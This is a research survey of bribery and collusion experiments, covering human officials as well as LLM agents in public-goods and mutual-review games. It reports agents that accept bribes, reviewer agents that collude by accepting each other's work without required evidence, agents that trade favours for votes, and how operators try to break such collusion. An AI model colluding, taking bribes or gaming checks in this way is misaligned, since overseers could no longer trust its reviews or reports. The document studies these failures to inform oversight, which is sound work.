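GPT members rarely offered bribes, so their bribes probably didn't cause the losses in the GPT groups. In the games with a scripted briber and no disclosure, the other GPT members offered self-interested leaders an average of 0.05 points a round. The smallest possible offer is 1 point, so they made offers in at most one case out of twenty. They offered about as much when there was no scripted briber. Yet when payments became possible, GPT members under self-interested leaders cut their contributions from 7.5 to 6.3 points a round.

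Payments of 0.05 points are far too small to account directly for a fall of 1.2 points. Perhaps being able to make payments changed how the agents thought about the game, or members sent each other points that would otherwise have gone into the pool. Baltaji and Varshney's comparison shows that allowing payments did harm, but it doesn't show that leaders selling leniency caused most of that harm.

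### Leaders that fine too much

Claude members hardly ever tried to pay their leader, and those that did got no reduction in fines comparable to the one GPT leaders gave. Several kinds of Claude leader fined these members more than others. Even so, Claude groups generally earned less than GPT groups, partly because of how Claude leaders used fines.

A fine removes points from the game, so it helps the group only if it leads to enough extra contributions. With five players, each contributed point adds $5\rho - 1$ points to the group's total. A 1-point fine therefore pays for itself if it raises contributions, now or later, by at least

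$$\frac{1}{5\rho-1}$$

That comes to 2 points when $\rho$ is 0.3 and 0.4 points when $\rho$ is 0.7. A leader should be much slower to fine members when the pool gives a poor return.

When payments became possible, self-interested Claude leaders raised their fines by 26%, although almost nobody was paying the leaders. Members that had offered nothing also lost more. The leaders may have been pressing for payments, or the mere mention of payments may have made them suspicious. The larger fines didn't increase cooperation, and contributions fell from 6.2 to 5.2 points. By a rough calculation, lower contributions account for about 6 of the 9.5 points that the group lost each round, and extra fines account for most of the rest.

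After the scripted member joined, the other members of these groups contributed as much as before, about 5.2 points each. Losing an ordinary member's contributions would have reduced the group's earnings by about 8 points a round, but they fell by 13. The leader's own contributions didn't change significantly either, so most of the other 5 points must have gone in fines. Some of those fines were probably wasted on the scripted member, whose script never changed.

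Fining too little also hurts the group. Under Claude leaders that put the group first, members contributed only about 2 points each, even when nobody could make payments. Baltaji and Varshney point out that these leaders coped best with the scripted member in the games without disclosure, where the group's earnings fell by only 2.6%, but their groups had little cooperation to lose. With the scripted member present, they earned 61.5 points a round, barely more than the 60.7 and 60.2 earned under the other Claude leaders.

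The same instruction worked better for GPT. Members contributed less under leaders that put the group first than under self-interested ones, but the group earned more, 97.2 points against 92.5 in the games with fines only. This is probably because these leaders destroyed fewer points through fines and put more of their own into the pool. An operator can't assume that one sentence about the common good will affect different models the same way.

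### One free rider that always pays

Without disclosure, the scripted member significantly lowered group earnings, by 15% to 19%, under every kind of leader except the Claude leaders that put the group first. With disclosure, it lowered them significantly under every kind of leader, by 18% to 26%. Because some loss is unavoidable when one of five members contributes nothing, Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much the group would lose if everyone else behaved as before, and subtracted this from the actual loss.

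Without disclosure, the excess for GPT groups was 2 to 9 percentage points, and was largest under leaders that put the group first. Members of those groups cut their contributions from 5.3 to 3.3 points, while members under self-interested leaders didn't change theirs. With disclosure, the excess was 11 to 17 percentage points for GPT and 12 to 14 for Claude.

The scripted member both free rides and bribes, and there was no version in which it only free rode, so we can't tell how much of the damage the bribe caused. Claude groups suffered about as much as GPT groups in most conditions, although Claude leaders gave payers no comparable leniency and other Claude members rarely copied the payments. This suggests that free riding alone caused much of the harm.

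The script also offered the same 1 point whatever the leader did. A real briber could raise its offer after a fine or write a more persuasive note, so these results may understate what a determined agent could achieve.

### Showing everyone what happened

With disclosure, every player saw each member's past contributions, fines and offers to the leader, and whether the leader had accepted those offers. The notes stayed private. Without disclosure, members saw only their own results.

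When nobody could make payments, GPT groups earned slightly more with disclosure, and Claude groups earned slightly more or slightly less, depending on the leader. Baltaji and Varshney don't report whether these differences are significant. Once payments were possible, disclosure lowered earnings by 7.3% under self-interested GPT leaders and raised them by 9.1% under Claude leaders that put the group first. The other four differences were small and could be due to chance.

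The effects of disclosure were mixed without the scripted briber, but with it, disclosure reduced earnings in all six cases, and five of the reductions were statistically significant. The largest losses were 15.2% under GPT leaders with a self-interested goal and 12.4% under GPT leaders whose goal also included the group's earnings. Under the self-interested leaders, members' contributions fell by about half, from 6.3 to 3.1 points. Under GPT leaders that put the group first, earnings fell by 3.5%, which could be due to chance.

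Ordinary GPT members' offers to the leader also rose 9-fold to 16-fold, depending on the leader's goal. Under self-interested leaders, the average offer rose from 0.05 points a round to a little under half a point. If members usually offered 1 point, they went from making an offer in one round out of twenty to almost every other round. The scripted member had shown them that they could pay 1 point, and they could see from the record what fines followed. Muthukrishna's remark about the price of a bribe describes this well. The result also resembles what Vaid found when coding agents could see that a check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

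Claude groups lost earnings even though bribery did not rise in the same way. With disclosure, members contributed 17% less under self-interested leaders and 38% less under leaders that put the group first. They may have stopped contributing once they could see that one member never did. Many people do the same in public-goods games, contributing only as long as others do.

Disclosure can therefore do harm by exposing a free rider or by revealing that the leader is corrupt. Baltaji and Varshney showed their players both kinds of information at once, and they propose showing them separately. A record of fines that leaves out payments might remind members of the threat of punishment without showing them how to avoid it.

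The contrast with people is less sharp than it seems. Disclosure helped Muthukrishna's players in most settings, but his experiment had no planted briber, the leader changed every round, and the public record didn't include names. Without a planted briber, disclosure had mixed effects on the AI groups too. Muthukrishna's theory predicts that disclosure helps least when leaders are weak and the pool pays little. Baltaji and Varshney varied both conditions but averaged over them in their main results, so we can't tell whether AI groups follow the same pattern.

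### Who should see the record

The group members in Baltaji and Varshney's study could see that their leader was letting a free rider go unpunished, but they could not overrule or replace it. They could only contribute less or start paying as well. By contrast, Engel and Zamir (2024), in *Is transparency a blessing or a curse?*, studied citizens who know which official is handling their case and can report misconduct to a higher authority. They tested whether this makes officials more accountable or exposes citizens to extortion.

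An AI agent's operator is a natural higher authority. It can read the complete log of offers and fines without showing it to the other agents, so it can keep such a log despite the losses from disclosure in these games. Those losses are a reason to be careful about copying the log into the agents' shared workspace, where an agent looking for an easier way to do its job would see the usual size of a bribe.

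An operator could also stop agents from paying the leader at all. GPT groups earned more in every version of the game when nobody could make payments, and this result doesn't depend on which members chose to pay. Payments are easy to block when they are points that pass through the experimenter's program, but harder to block when the payment is half a set of tests, because agents that work together need to be able to help each other.

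## Staff rotation and replacing a corrupted agent

An operator can keep changing which agents work together, since it can hardly forbid them to help each other. Governments rotate officials in the same way. According to U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review focused on customs services, Germany in 1998 ordered rotation every five years for federal posts at high risk of corruption. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they rotated their customs staff.

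In the recipient's inequality, rotation lowers $V$, the value of future dealings with the briber. The Bonn bribery game gives an idea of how much rotation this takes. An official there gives up 6 points by returning a favour. At each later meeting, a bribe of $t$ points leaves the official $3t-6$ points better off than honest dealing would. Suppose that the firm never again pays an official who has let it down, and that the official expects $N$ more meetings with the firm. Returning the favour then pays if

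$$N(3t-6)\ \ge\ 6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{t-2}$$

A bribe of 6 points works if $N$, the expected number of future meetings between the firm and the same official, is at least 0.5. Suppose a firm expects to need about 20 more permits, without knowing which will be the last. If the office picks one of ten officials at random each time, $N$ is 2 and the bribe still works. With a hundred officials, $N$ is 0.2, and a selfish official does better to keep the money and act honestly. Rotation within a small team may therefore do little to prevent bribery.

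The calculation also assumes that the firm recognises the official when they meet again. Otherwise it can't stop paying an official who cheated it. An operator could give its agents new names for every task, which a ministry can't do with its staff.

### Changing partners every round

Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, compared fixed and changing partners in the Bonn game. An earlier version, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), contains the detailed results and gives several reasons to doubt that rotation would work. Cities have bribed International Olympic Committee members even though they deal with them only once. People in trust games return favours to strangers they will never meet again. In public-goods games, some experimenters found that people contribute more with fixed partners, while others found no difference or the reverse.

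Theory doesn't help either, because selfish players who know which round is the last never bribe, with or without rotation.

Abbink ran three sessions of 18 people in March 1999. In each session, a computer split the players into three groups of three firms and three officials, and paired them at random within their group every round. The players knew that their partners changed, but not that the groups were so small. A firm therefore met the same official in about a third of the rounds without being able to tell. Abbink compared these players with the 18 fixed pairs who had played under otherwise identical rules, with a 0.3% risk of expulsion for each accepted bribe.

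| | Same partner throughout | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in points | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official made the corrupt choice | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more firms offered after a corrupt choice than after an honest one | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| Average earnings per player and round | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Offers fell by 44% and corrupt choices by 67%. Both changes were statistically significant, although the rotated players formed only nine independent groups. Firms offered nothing in two-thirds of the rounds.

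Officials refused offers of a given size about as often as before, but more of them took the money and then acted honestly instead of returning the favour. An operator that measured only the share of offers its agents accept would have missed this improvement.

Rotation also meant that the firms roughly broke even on bribery, which had been profitable with a fixed partner. A corrupt choice is worth 20 points to a firm, and the firms gained about 2.9 points a round from such choices while spending up to 2.3 on offers and fees. A firm also lost about 3 points on average per accepted bribe through the risk of expulsion.

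Firms still offered more after an official made a corrupt choice than after an honest one, even though the next official was usually somebody else. This was true of 16 of the 18 firms that had experienced both kinds of choice. They couldn't reward an official directly, so they had probably drawn conclusions about officials in general.

### Later experiments and real customs offices

Later experiments give more consistent results for officials than for bribers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning any bribe they took. Rotation lowered the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of corrupt decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes.

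Fisar and colleagues show that this fits a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when they have more to lose. Making an offer that the official turns down is a mistake that loses the briber little. An AI agent would lose even less, because it needs only one sentence to make an offer, so an operator that rotates its reviewers shouldn't expect the offers to stop.

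Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return favours to strangers and more likely to just keep the money. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes. The change among Chinese firms was not significant. Bühren discusses social norms of trust and reciprocity as a possible reason, but a significant effect in only one country doesn't show that the two countries differ.

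*Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) contradicts Abbink. It reports an experiment with a modified version of his game, in which there was less bribery without rotation than with it, and the number of rounds between rotations had no effect. On balance, the laboratory evidence still favours rotation, but Abbink's large effect evidently doesn't hold in every variant of the game.

Evidence from real offices is weaker. According to U4, Moldova moved 168 customs employees in the second half of 2002. After 80% of the staff at the Cahul office had changed, the customs administration reported that the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. That figure covers one office for one week and comes from the body that ordered the transfers, and the new staff may have been on their best behaviour. In a Kenyan survey of 107 customs workers, 70% agreed that rotation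 had raised revenue.

U4 also collects cases in which rotation failed or made matters worse:

- In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings.
- In Benin, customs officials paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes to recover the money.
- A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminals.

In an economic model by Bayar, rotation can increase corruption because it creates work for intermediaries. Getting to know each new official is no longer worthwhile for a single client, but a broker who stays in place can do so and sell the connection to many clients. Faster rotation makes each connection less profitable for the broker too. In a team of AI agents, a coordinator that stays while the others change could fill the broker's role, and so could a shared file of notes on which reviewers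 accept help.

Rotation has drawbacks that Abbink's game leaves out. Officials need training for each new post, and they lose what they knew about local cases and clients. U4 reports that a badly planned rotation in El Salvador left some customs staff without necessary system access and caused widespread delays. An AI agent's general skills stay in the model, so the operator can start a trained replacement at once. The replacement lacks only what its predecessor had learned on the job, such as which parts of the program are fragile.

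But a replacement that runs on the same model has the same inclinations. Auditing has a milder version of this problem. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China, which raise doubts about mandatory rotation there. Two copies of one model are more alike than any two colleagues, so whatever persuaded the first copy may well persuade the second.

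### How two reviewers stop asking for evidence

An operator that discovers a corrupt pair of agents will probably want to replace one or both of them. Cahyono tested whether this works in the game where two agents check each other's work. The rule requires complete logs, which the agents can't send each other, so the only permitted verdict is to reject, but accepting usually earns more.

The game comes from an earlier study by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who found that agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 94% of runs across ten models. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *PROVE*. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. In their version $p$ is 87%, so accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule also learns after most episodes that its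 verdict was "wrong". This pressure grows as the agents get better at their work.

Luo and colleagues traced the change through the private notes that agents write after each episode. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting such work switched to accepting it in 64% of cases after a note that loosened the rule, compared with 11% after other notes.

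Cahyono began where Shi and colleagues had stopped. Pairs of agents checked Python functions and exchanged messages until there had been two episodes in which each agent accepted the other's work. Cahyono then saved both agents' memories and restarted from that point many times, changing one thing each time. The experiment used 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs. Every comparison used the same histories, so differences between pairs can't explain the results.

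The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted, mostly over the next five episodes.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
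| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One new agent, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One new agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two new agents, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two new agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stopped, no memory of past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stopped, no memory of private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
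| Reward stopped, no memory of reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

### Ending the reward and adding a penalty

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their 450 episodes, so the reward clearly started the collusion. But DeepSeek and Gemini pairs colluded almost as much as before even when every episode opened with a notice that the operator no longer gave rewards. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded less after the notice, but the drop was not consistent across histories. For GPT-6-Luna pairs, it made no difference whether their standing instructions still asked them to maximise reward.

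One explanation is that agents repeat what they have done before. Cahyono tested this by cutting histories off before the first collusive episode, at a point when the agents had mostly rejected, and then changing the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agent's next verdict was to accept in 88 of 90 cases, so the agents weren't stuck in a habit of rejecting. This test is a bit lenient, because the new rule let them do what the reward had favoured all along.

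Some pairs of agents had openly agreed to accept each other's work, while in others each agent had privately loosened the rule. Both behaviors persisted about equally after the reward stopped.

The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the complete log. When it came without an explanation, it had no significant effect in any model, possibly because it was too small. Each agent earns 10 points for its own correct verdict and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. When both have done good work and both accept, each gets 20 points, or 10 after the penalty. An agent that goes back to rejecting while its partner keeps accepting also gets 10. The penalty therefore cancelled the gain from breaking the rule, but obeying earned more points only when the partner's work was faulty. Cahyono didn't try a larger penalty.

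When the audit message said that the agent had broken the rule by accepting work without the complete log, collusion among GPT-6-Luna pairs fell to 19%, and it fell in all 15 histories. The penalty was unchanged, so the wording caused the drop. The wording had much less effect on the other two models, and the change in Gemini could be due to chance.

Penalising only the acceptance of faulty work would be harder still. Luo and colleagues calculate that if 87% of the work is correct, the extra penalty would have to be more than about eleven times the ordinary reward for a correct verdict, and would have to rise as agents became more reliable.

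### Replacing one of the two agents

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, so a fresh agent of the same model took its place. The new agent kept its predecessor's name, and in the main runs neither agent learned of the change.

With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. The remaining agent still broke the rule by accepting work without the log. GPT-6-Luna did this in 73% of its verdicts, DeepSeek in 99% and Gemini in 56%. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did it less often than with their old partners, so a rule-abiding colleague had some influence. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new changed nothing, and it never mentioned the replacement when explaining those verdicts.

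Cahyono's newcomers refused to join in, whereas Vaid's coding agents readily copied a teammate's cheat when they could see that an automatic check had accepted it. The newcomers received no verdict reports once the reward had stopped, so they had little evidence that their partner was breaking the rule and none that breaking it brought a reward.

With the reward in place, collusion came back. Cahyono counted it as re-established when both agents had accepted in two of the next five episodes. The study also paired each colluder with newcomers running on other models.

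| Colluder that stayed | Newcomer | Runs in which collusion formed again | Same models, both agents new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
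| Gemini | Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Collusion was more common when a new agent joined a colluder than when both agents were new, except between two DeepSeek agents, which always colluded either way. Using a different company's model as the replacement didn't prevent collusion, though some combinations took much longer to collude than others.

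Most of the results can be explained without assuming that the old colluder corrupts the newcomer. Two new agents must both learn that accepting benefits them, whereas a newcomer paired with a colluder is the only one who still has to learn it. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of their verdicts next to a colluder, compared with 31% when both agents were new, and that difference could easily be chance. DeepSeek newcomers accepted in 79% either way. Only Gemini newcomers were clearly affected by their partner's history, accepting in 49% of verdicts beside a Gemini colluder and in 22% without one. A DeepSeek colluder had a similar effect on them.

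For an operator, this means that replacing the offender fails mostly because of the reward, which teaches each new agent the same lesson.

### What the agents remember

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history once the reward had stopped. When the reward was still in place, collusion started again after the wipe, and DeepSeek pairs were back to colluding in 79% of episodes within the next five.

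Deleting part of the memory worked much less reliably. GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding when they lost their past messages, but DeepSeek pairs carried on whichever part Cahyono removed. Gemini pairs fell in between, and their results depended on how the collusion had begun. Without their past messages, pairs that had loosened the rule privately colluded in 22% of episodes, while pairs that had made an open agreement still colluded in 96%, probably because they had restated the agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

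Private notes had little effect in any model, although Luo and colleagues found that they predict when an agent will start to break the rule. Perhaps a note helps an agent talk itself into the first breach, and is no longer needed once the agent's record is full of breaches. Or the note may only reflect a change that would have happened anyway.

In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono limited the agents' memory to their most recent episodes after the reward stopped. Agents that remembered two episodes stopped colluding at once. Those that remembered five colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, when they no longer remembered any rewarded episodes. Agents with full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes after ten rounds. This fits the suspicion that a long memory would stabilise a corrupt arrangement in which neither side had ever cheated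 the other.

However, an agent that loses its history also loses what it has learned about the job, much as a transferred customs officer loses local knowledge. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the memory and retrained the model. During training they rewarded an agent for basing its verdicts on the evidence it had received, even when the game marked those verdicts as wrong. After fewer than 200 training runs, Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 1% of episodes on new task sequences, down from 65%, with no detectable loss in the quality of its own work. The retrained agent also kept refusing when its partner was an untrained agent that accepted without evidence.

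Where the full log could get through, the retrained model accepted as readily as before once the log had arrived, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything. It still sometimes argued in its notes for loosening the rule, but its next verdict went along with such a note in 9% of cases, compared with 72% before training.

### Making the rule possible to follow

Cahyono's simplest and most effective change was a notice telling the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. Cahyono then planted errors in one agent's work for three episodes and counted how often its partner accepted the work.

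Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. The colluding agents kept their memories and their partners, and nobody had to detect the collusion first. They had learned to accept a summary when the log was unavailable, and they stopped relying on summaries once they could get the log.

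This helps operators whose rules are impossible to follow. It helps less against a bribed reviewer, which can see that the code is faulty but passes it in exchange for something it wants. The operator may still be able to remove the reviewer's reason for taking the bribe, for example by giving it more time to write its tests if it is behind schedule.

These results come mainly from one game and from pairs that had started to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. A pilot with GPT-6-Luna on database questions, using five histories, gave partly different results. A notice that the reward had ended cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% in the main experiment. As before, the old colluder kept breaking the rule alongside a newcomer that never did.

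### Where the comparison with rotation breaks down

Cahyono's agents don't pay each other, which affects what we can learn about rotation from their behaviour. An official in the Bonn game profits from returning a favour only if the same firm pays again, whereas an agent in Cahyono's game earns 10 points for accepting correct work whoever its partner is. Its gain from breaking the rule never depended on $V$, so separating it from its partner did little to reduce that gain.

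The replacement results are therefore weak evidence against rotating agents to prevent bribery. They show that rotation fails when an agent benefits from breaking the rule even without a bribe. If misconduct continues after an operator rotates its agents, the cause may be its scoring system rather than a private deal.

One of Cahyono's side experiments came closer to bribery. One agent admitted to its partner that its answer might be wrong and asked the partner to accept it anyway, in some cases adding, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." Agents that had been colluding agreed in 2 of 27 cases, and agents that hadn't never did. In another side experiment, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the full log, and its partner lost 10 points if it answered honestly. None of the agents lied, although those from colluding pairs had just accepted most of the work without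 the log. So these agents had learned to ignore one rule, but they showed hardly any loyalty to each other. All of them ran on GPT-6-Luna, and other models might behave differently.

The second difference is that Cahyono's newcomers remembered nothing, while a customs officer who moves to a new border post remembers how bribery worked at the old one. U4 cites a theory of corruption by Della Porta and Vannucci in which staff transfers can spread this know-how to new places. A closer parallel would be to put together two colluders from different pairs.

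Cahyono's figures for the remaining colluder suggest how often two experienced colluders would both accept if they were shuffled together. If each accepted as often as the remaining colluder did beside a newcomer with the reward stopped, and independently of the other, both would accept in 53% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 98% with DeepSeek and 31% with Gemini. The real figures might be higher, because GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted more often beside a fellow colluder than beside a newcomer. On this estimate, shuffling experienced colluders would preserve much of the collusion that ended when one was replaced with a fresh agent.

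### Rotating agents that keep their memory

No published experiment seems to have rotated experienced language-model agents in a bribery game. The nearest tests used much simpler price-setting programs. These use Q-learning, which means they build a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and mostly choose the best one. Two such programs that learn together often end up setting prices above the competitive level.

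Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs, then matched programs from different pairs without letting them learn any further. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The average fell from 0.67 with the original partner to 0.13 with a new one, so rotation removed 80% of the overcharging even though the programs kept everything they had learned.

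Agents that keep learning can recover some of the collusion lost when a partner is replaced. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an earlier experiment in which Calvano and colleagues gave their pricing programs new partners and let them continue learning. The extra profit from collusion fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds as the new partners adapted to each other. With the reward in place, most of Cahyono's pairs were colluding again within five episodes of a replacement.

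Strangers probably disrupt one kind of collusion and not the other because the agents have learned different things. A pricing program learns which price to set after each combination of its own and its rival's last prices, and that knowledge is useless with a rival that reacts differently. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion could survive a change of partner when each program could see only its own past price, because this restriction forced the programs to learn simpler patterns. Cahyono's agents had learned an even simpler lesson, that a summary is good enough, and they could apply it with any partner.

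A bribed reviewer might have learned that a particular coding agent always delivers the tests it promises, which is useless once rotation gives the reviewer a new partner. It might also have learned that passing faulty code in return for help goes unpunished. That lesson applies to every partner, and a reviewer that keeps its memory takes it along to the next one.

To find out which lesson agents learn, an experimenter could let several pairs trade bribes for favours until this became routine, then save each pair's history and continue it in three ways. The reviewer could keep its partner, get a coding agent from another corrupt pair, or get one with an equally long but honest history. If bribery collapsed even between strangers who were both used to it, rotation would work on AI agents much as it did on Abbink's students. The experimenter should also vary whether agents can tell the group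 who keeps their promises, because such gossip was enough to restore favours between strangers in the donation game that Zhu and colleagues studied.

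## Pay, shared responsibility and reporting

Better pay is a common proposal for keeping officials honest, and unlike rotation it doesn't break up working relationships. Abbink (2002), in *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption*, gives three reasons why it might work. Well-paid officials lose more if they are fired for taking a bribe. Good salaries attract more honest and competent applicants. Officials may find it harder to excuse taking a bribe if they earn more than the people it would hurt. Abbink cites a cross-country study by Van Rijckeghem and Weder, in which businesspeople perceived more corruption where public salaries were low compared with manufacturing wages. But a comparison of countries can't show which of these reasons matters.

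### Poor victims and rich victims

Abbink's experiment tests only whether officials hold back when their victims earn less than they do. He used the Bonn bribery game with its 0.3% risk of expulsion, but the victims were twelve "workers" in each session, who evaluated transcripts of group discussions and couldn't bribe anyone. Every corrupt choice took 4 points from each worker. The workers earned 30 points a round in one treatment, less than any official who avoided expulsion, and 90 points in the other, more than any official could earn. Only the officials knew what the workers earned, and the officials' own payoffs were the same in both treatments.

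Officials made the corrupt choice in 34% of rounds when the workers were poor and in 36% when they were rich. Firms offered an average of 2.57 and 2.64 points, respectively. Abbink concludes that raising public salaries would not reduce corruption by making officials feel that corruption is unfair. That conclusion is too strong for a study with 12 pairs per treatment, in which individual officials' rates of corrupt choices ranged from 0% to 97%. The data are compatible with a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

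The workers couldn't bribe anyone, but this also seems to have made little difference. In the earlier version with the same risk of expulsion, where the victims were other players, officials made the corrupt choice in 43% of rounds. If people spare victims who aren't corrupt themselves, as Barr and Serra propose, we would expect a larger difference, though the samples are again small.

Abbink didn't vary the officials' own pay, so he didn't test whether the fear of losing a good job deters them from taking bribes. In van Veldhuizen's laboratory study, which varied that pay, better-paid officials accepted fewer bribes.

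An operator could use that fear by paying a reviewing agent a bonus for each review and ending the bonus when it catches the agent taking a bribe. If the bonus is $w$ points and $n$ reviews remain, the agent gains from the bribe only if

$$b + V > k + p\,(F + nw) + m$$

In the code-review example, with one check in ten, the reviewer could gain 9 points by taking the bribe, against an expected loss of 7. A bonus of 2 points for each of the next 20 reviews puts another 40 points at risk and raises the expected loss to 11, so the reviewer refuses. With fewer than ten reviews left, the expected loss falls below 9 and the reviewer accepts, so a bonus is a poor safeguard for an agent that the operator is about to shut down.

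### Managers who are paid and elected

Pay can also give agents something to make deals about. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five AI agents contribute to a common pool. Every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages, they elect one of themselves as manager. The manager can fine or reward the others, and each token it spends takes 3 tokens from the target or gives it 3. All the agents are instructed to maximise their own earnings.

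The job pays 5 tokens a round, or 25 tokens until the next election. A candidate that promises three voters 3 tokens each would have to spend only 3 of its own. Seyedin and colleagues counted the private deal offers agents made per 100 turns, where a turn is one agent playing one round.

| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 tokens a round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
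| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues write that five of the six models begin trading favours when the job is paid, but by their figures only three traded none when it was unpaid. Grok's rate is about seven messages in five games. Deals became less common when the manager had to pay 3 tokens a round for the job, which supports the idea that agents were responding to its value. All six models are well behind current models.

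These deals aren't bribes in the sense of a payment for breaking a duty. The rules allowed candidates to send private deal messages, and no voter had a duty to choose the best manager. Some of the offers look harmless. In one example, Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate. In another, which doesn't involve a vote, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same.

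Agents completed only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. If the voter had already voted as agreed in the deals the manager broke, voters that kept their side received the reward only about one time in three. A briber with that record would soon have trouble finding partners if they could remember it or hear about it.

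Seyedin and colleagues varied who could see the manager's fines and rewards, but didn't test what happens when everyone can see the deals. They measured how often agents broke public promises about their contributions. When everyone could see the fines and the reasons for them, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When the manager fined agents anonymously, those three models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. With five games per condition and no estimate of how much the games varied, the small increases could be chance.

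Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running on a single model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues compare this to leaders who entrench themselves, because the challengers split the opposition vote. But in the mixed groups with elected managers, agents contributed something in at least 99% of turns, so voters may have had little reason to replace the manager. A better test would be whether voters remove a manager that takes payments from free riders.

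### Two officials instead of one

Many organisations require two people to approve an important decision, which anti-corruption guides call the four-eyes principle. If two officials each have a veto and each independently goes along with a bribe with probability $q$, both go along with probability $q^2$. If $q$ is 25%, the bribe should work only about 6% of the time.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 people in Munich. A briber could offer up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. Officials who accepted then chose whether to deliver a favour, which gave the briber 16 points but took 4 from each official and 24 from the public. The "public" was either four other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders, and results did not differ significantly between the two. The same people played together for ten rounds.

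When two officials decided together, each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the honest option took effect.

| | One official decides | Two officials, each paid the full bribe | Two officials split the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes that bought the favour, as a share of possible deals | 25% | 47% | 42% |
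| Average offer, in points | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

(When two officials split the bribe, they also split the cost of the favour.)

Adding a second official made corruption more common, even though either official could have stopped it. The increase was significant in both versions. Splitting the bribe made bribers offer more but did little to deter them.

An honest official in this game gives up later bribes, and two officials seem to have been better at seeing this than one. Pairs delivered more often than single officials after large bribes but not after small ones. Schikora analysed the officials' messages and found that arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the public. People who profit together may also feel less guilty. In a lying game, people were more corrupt when they shared the profit equally with a partner than when they worked alone.

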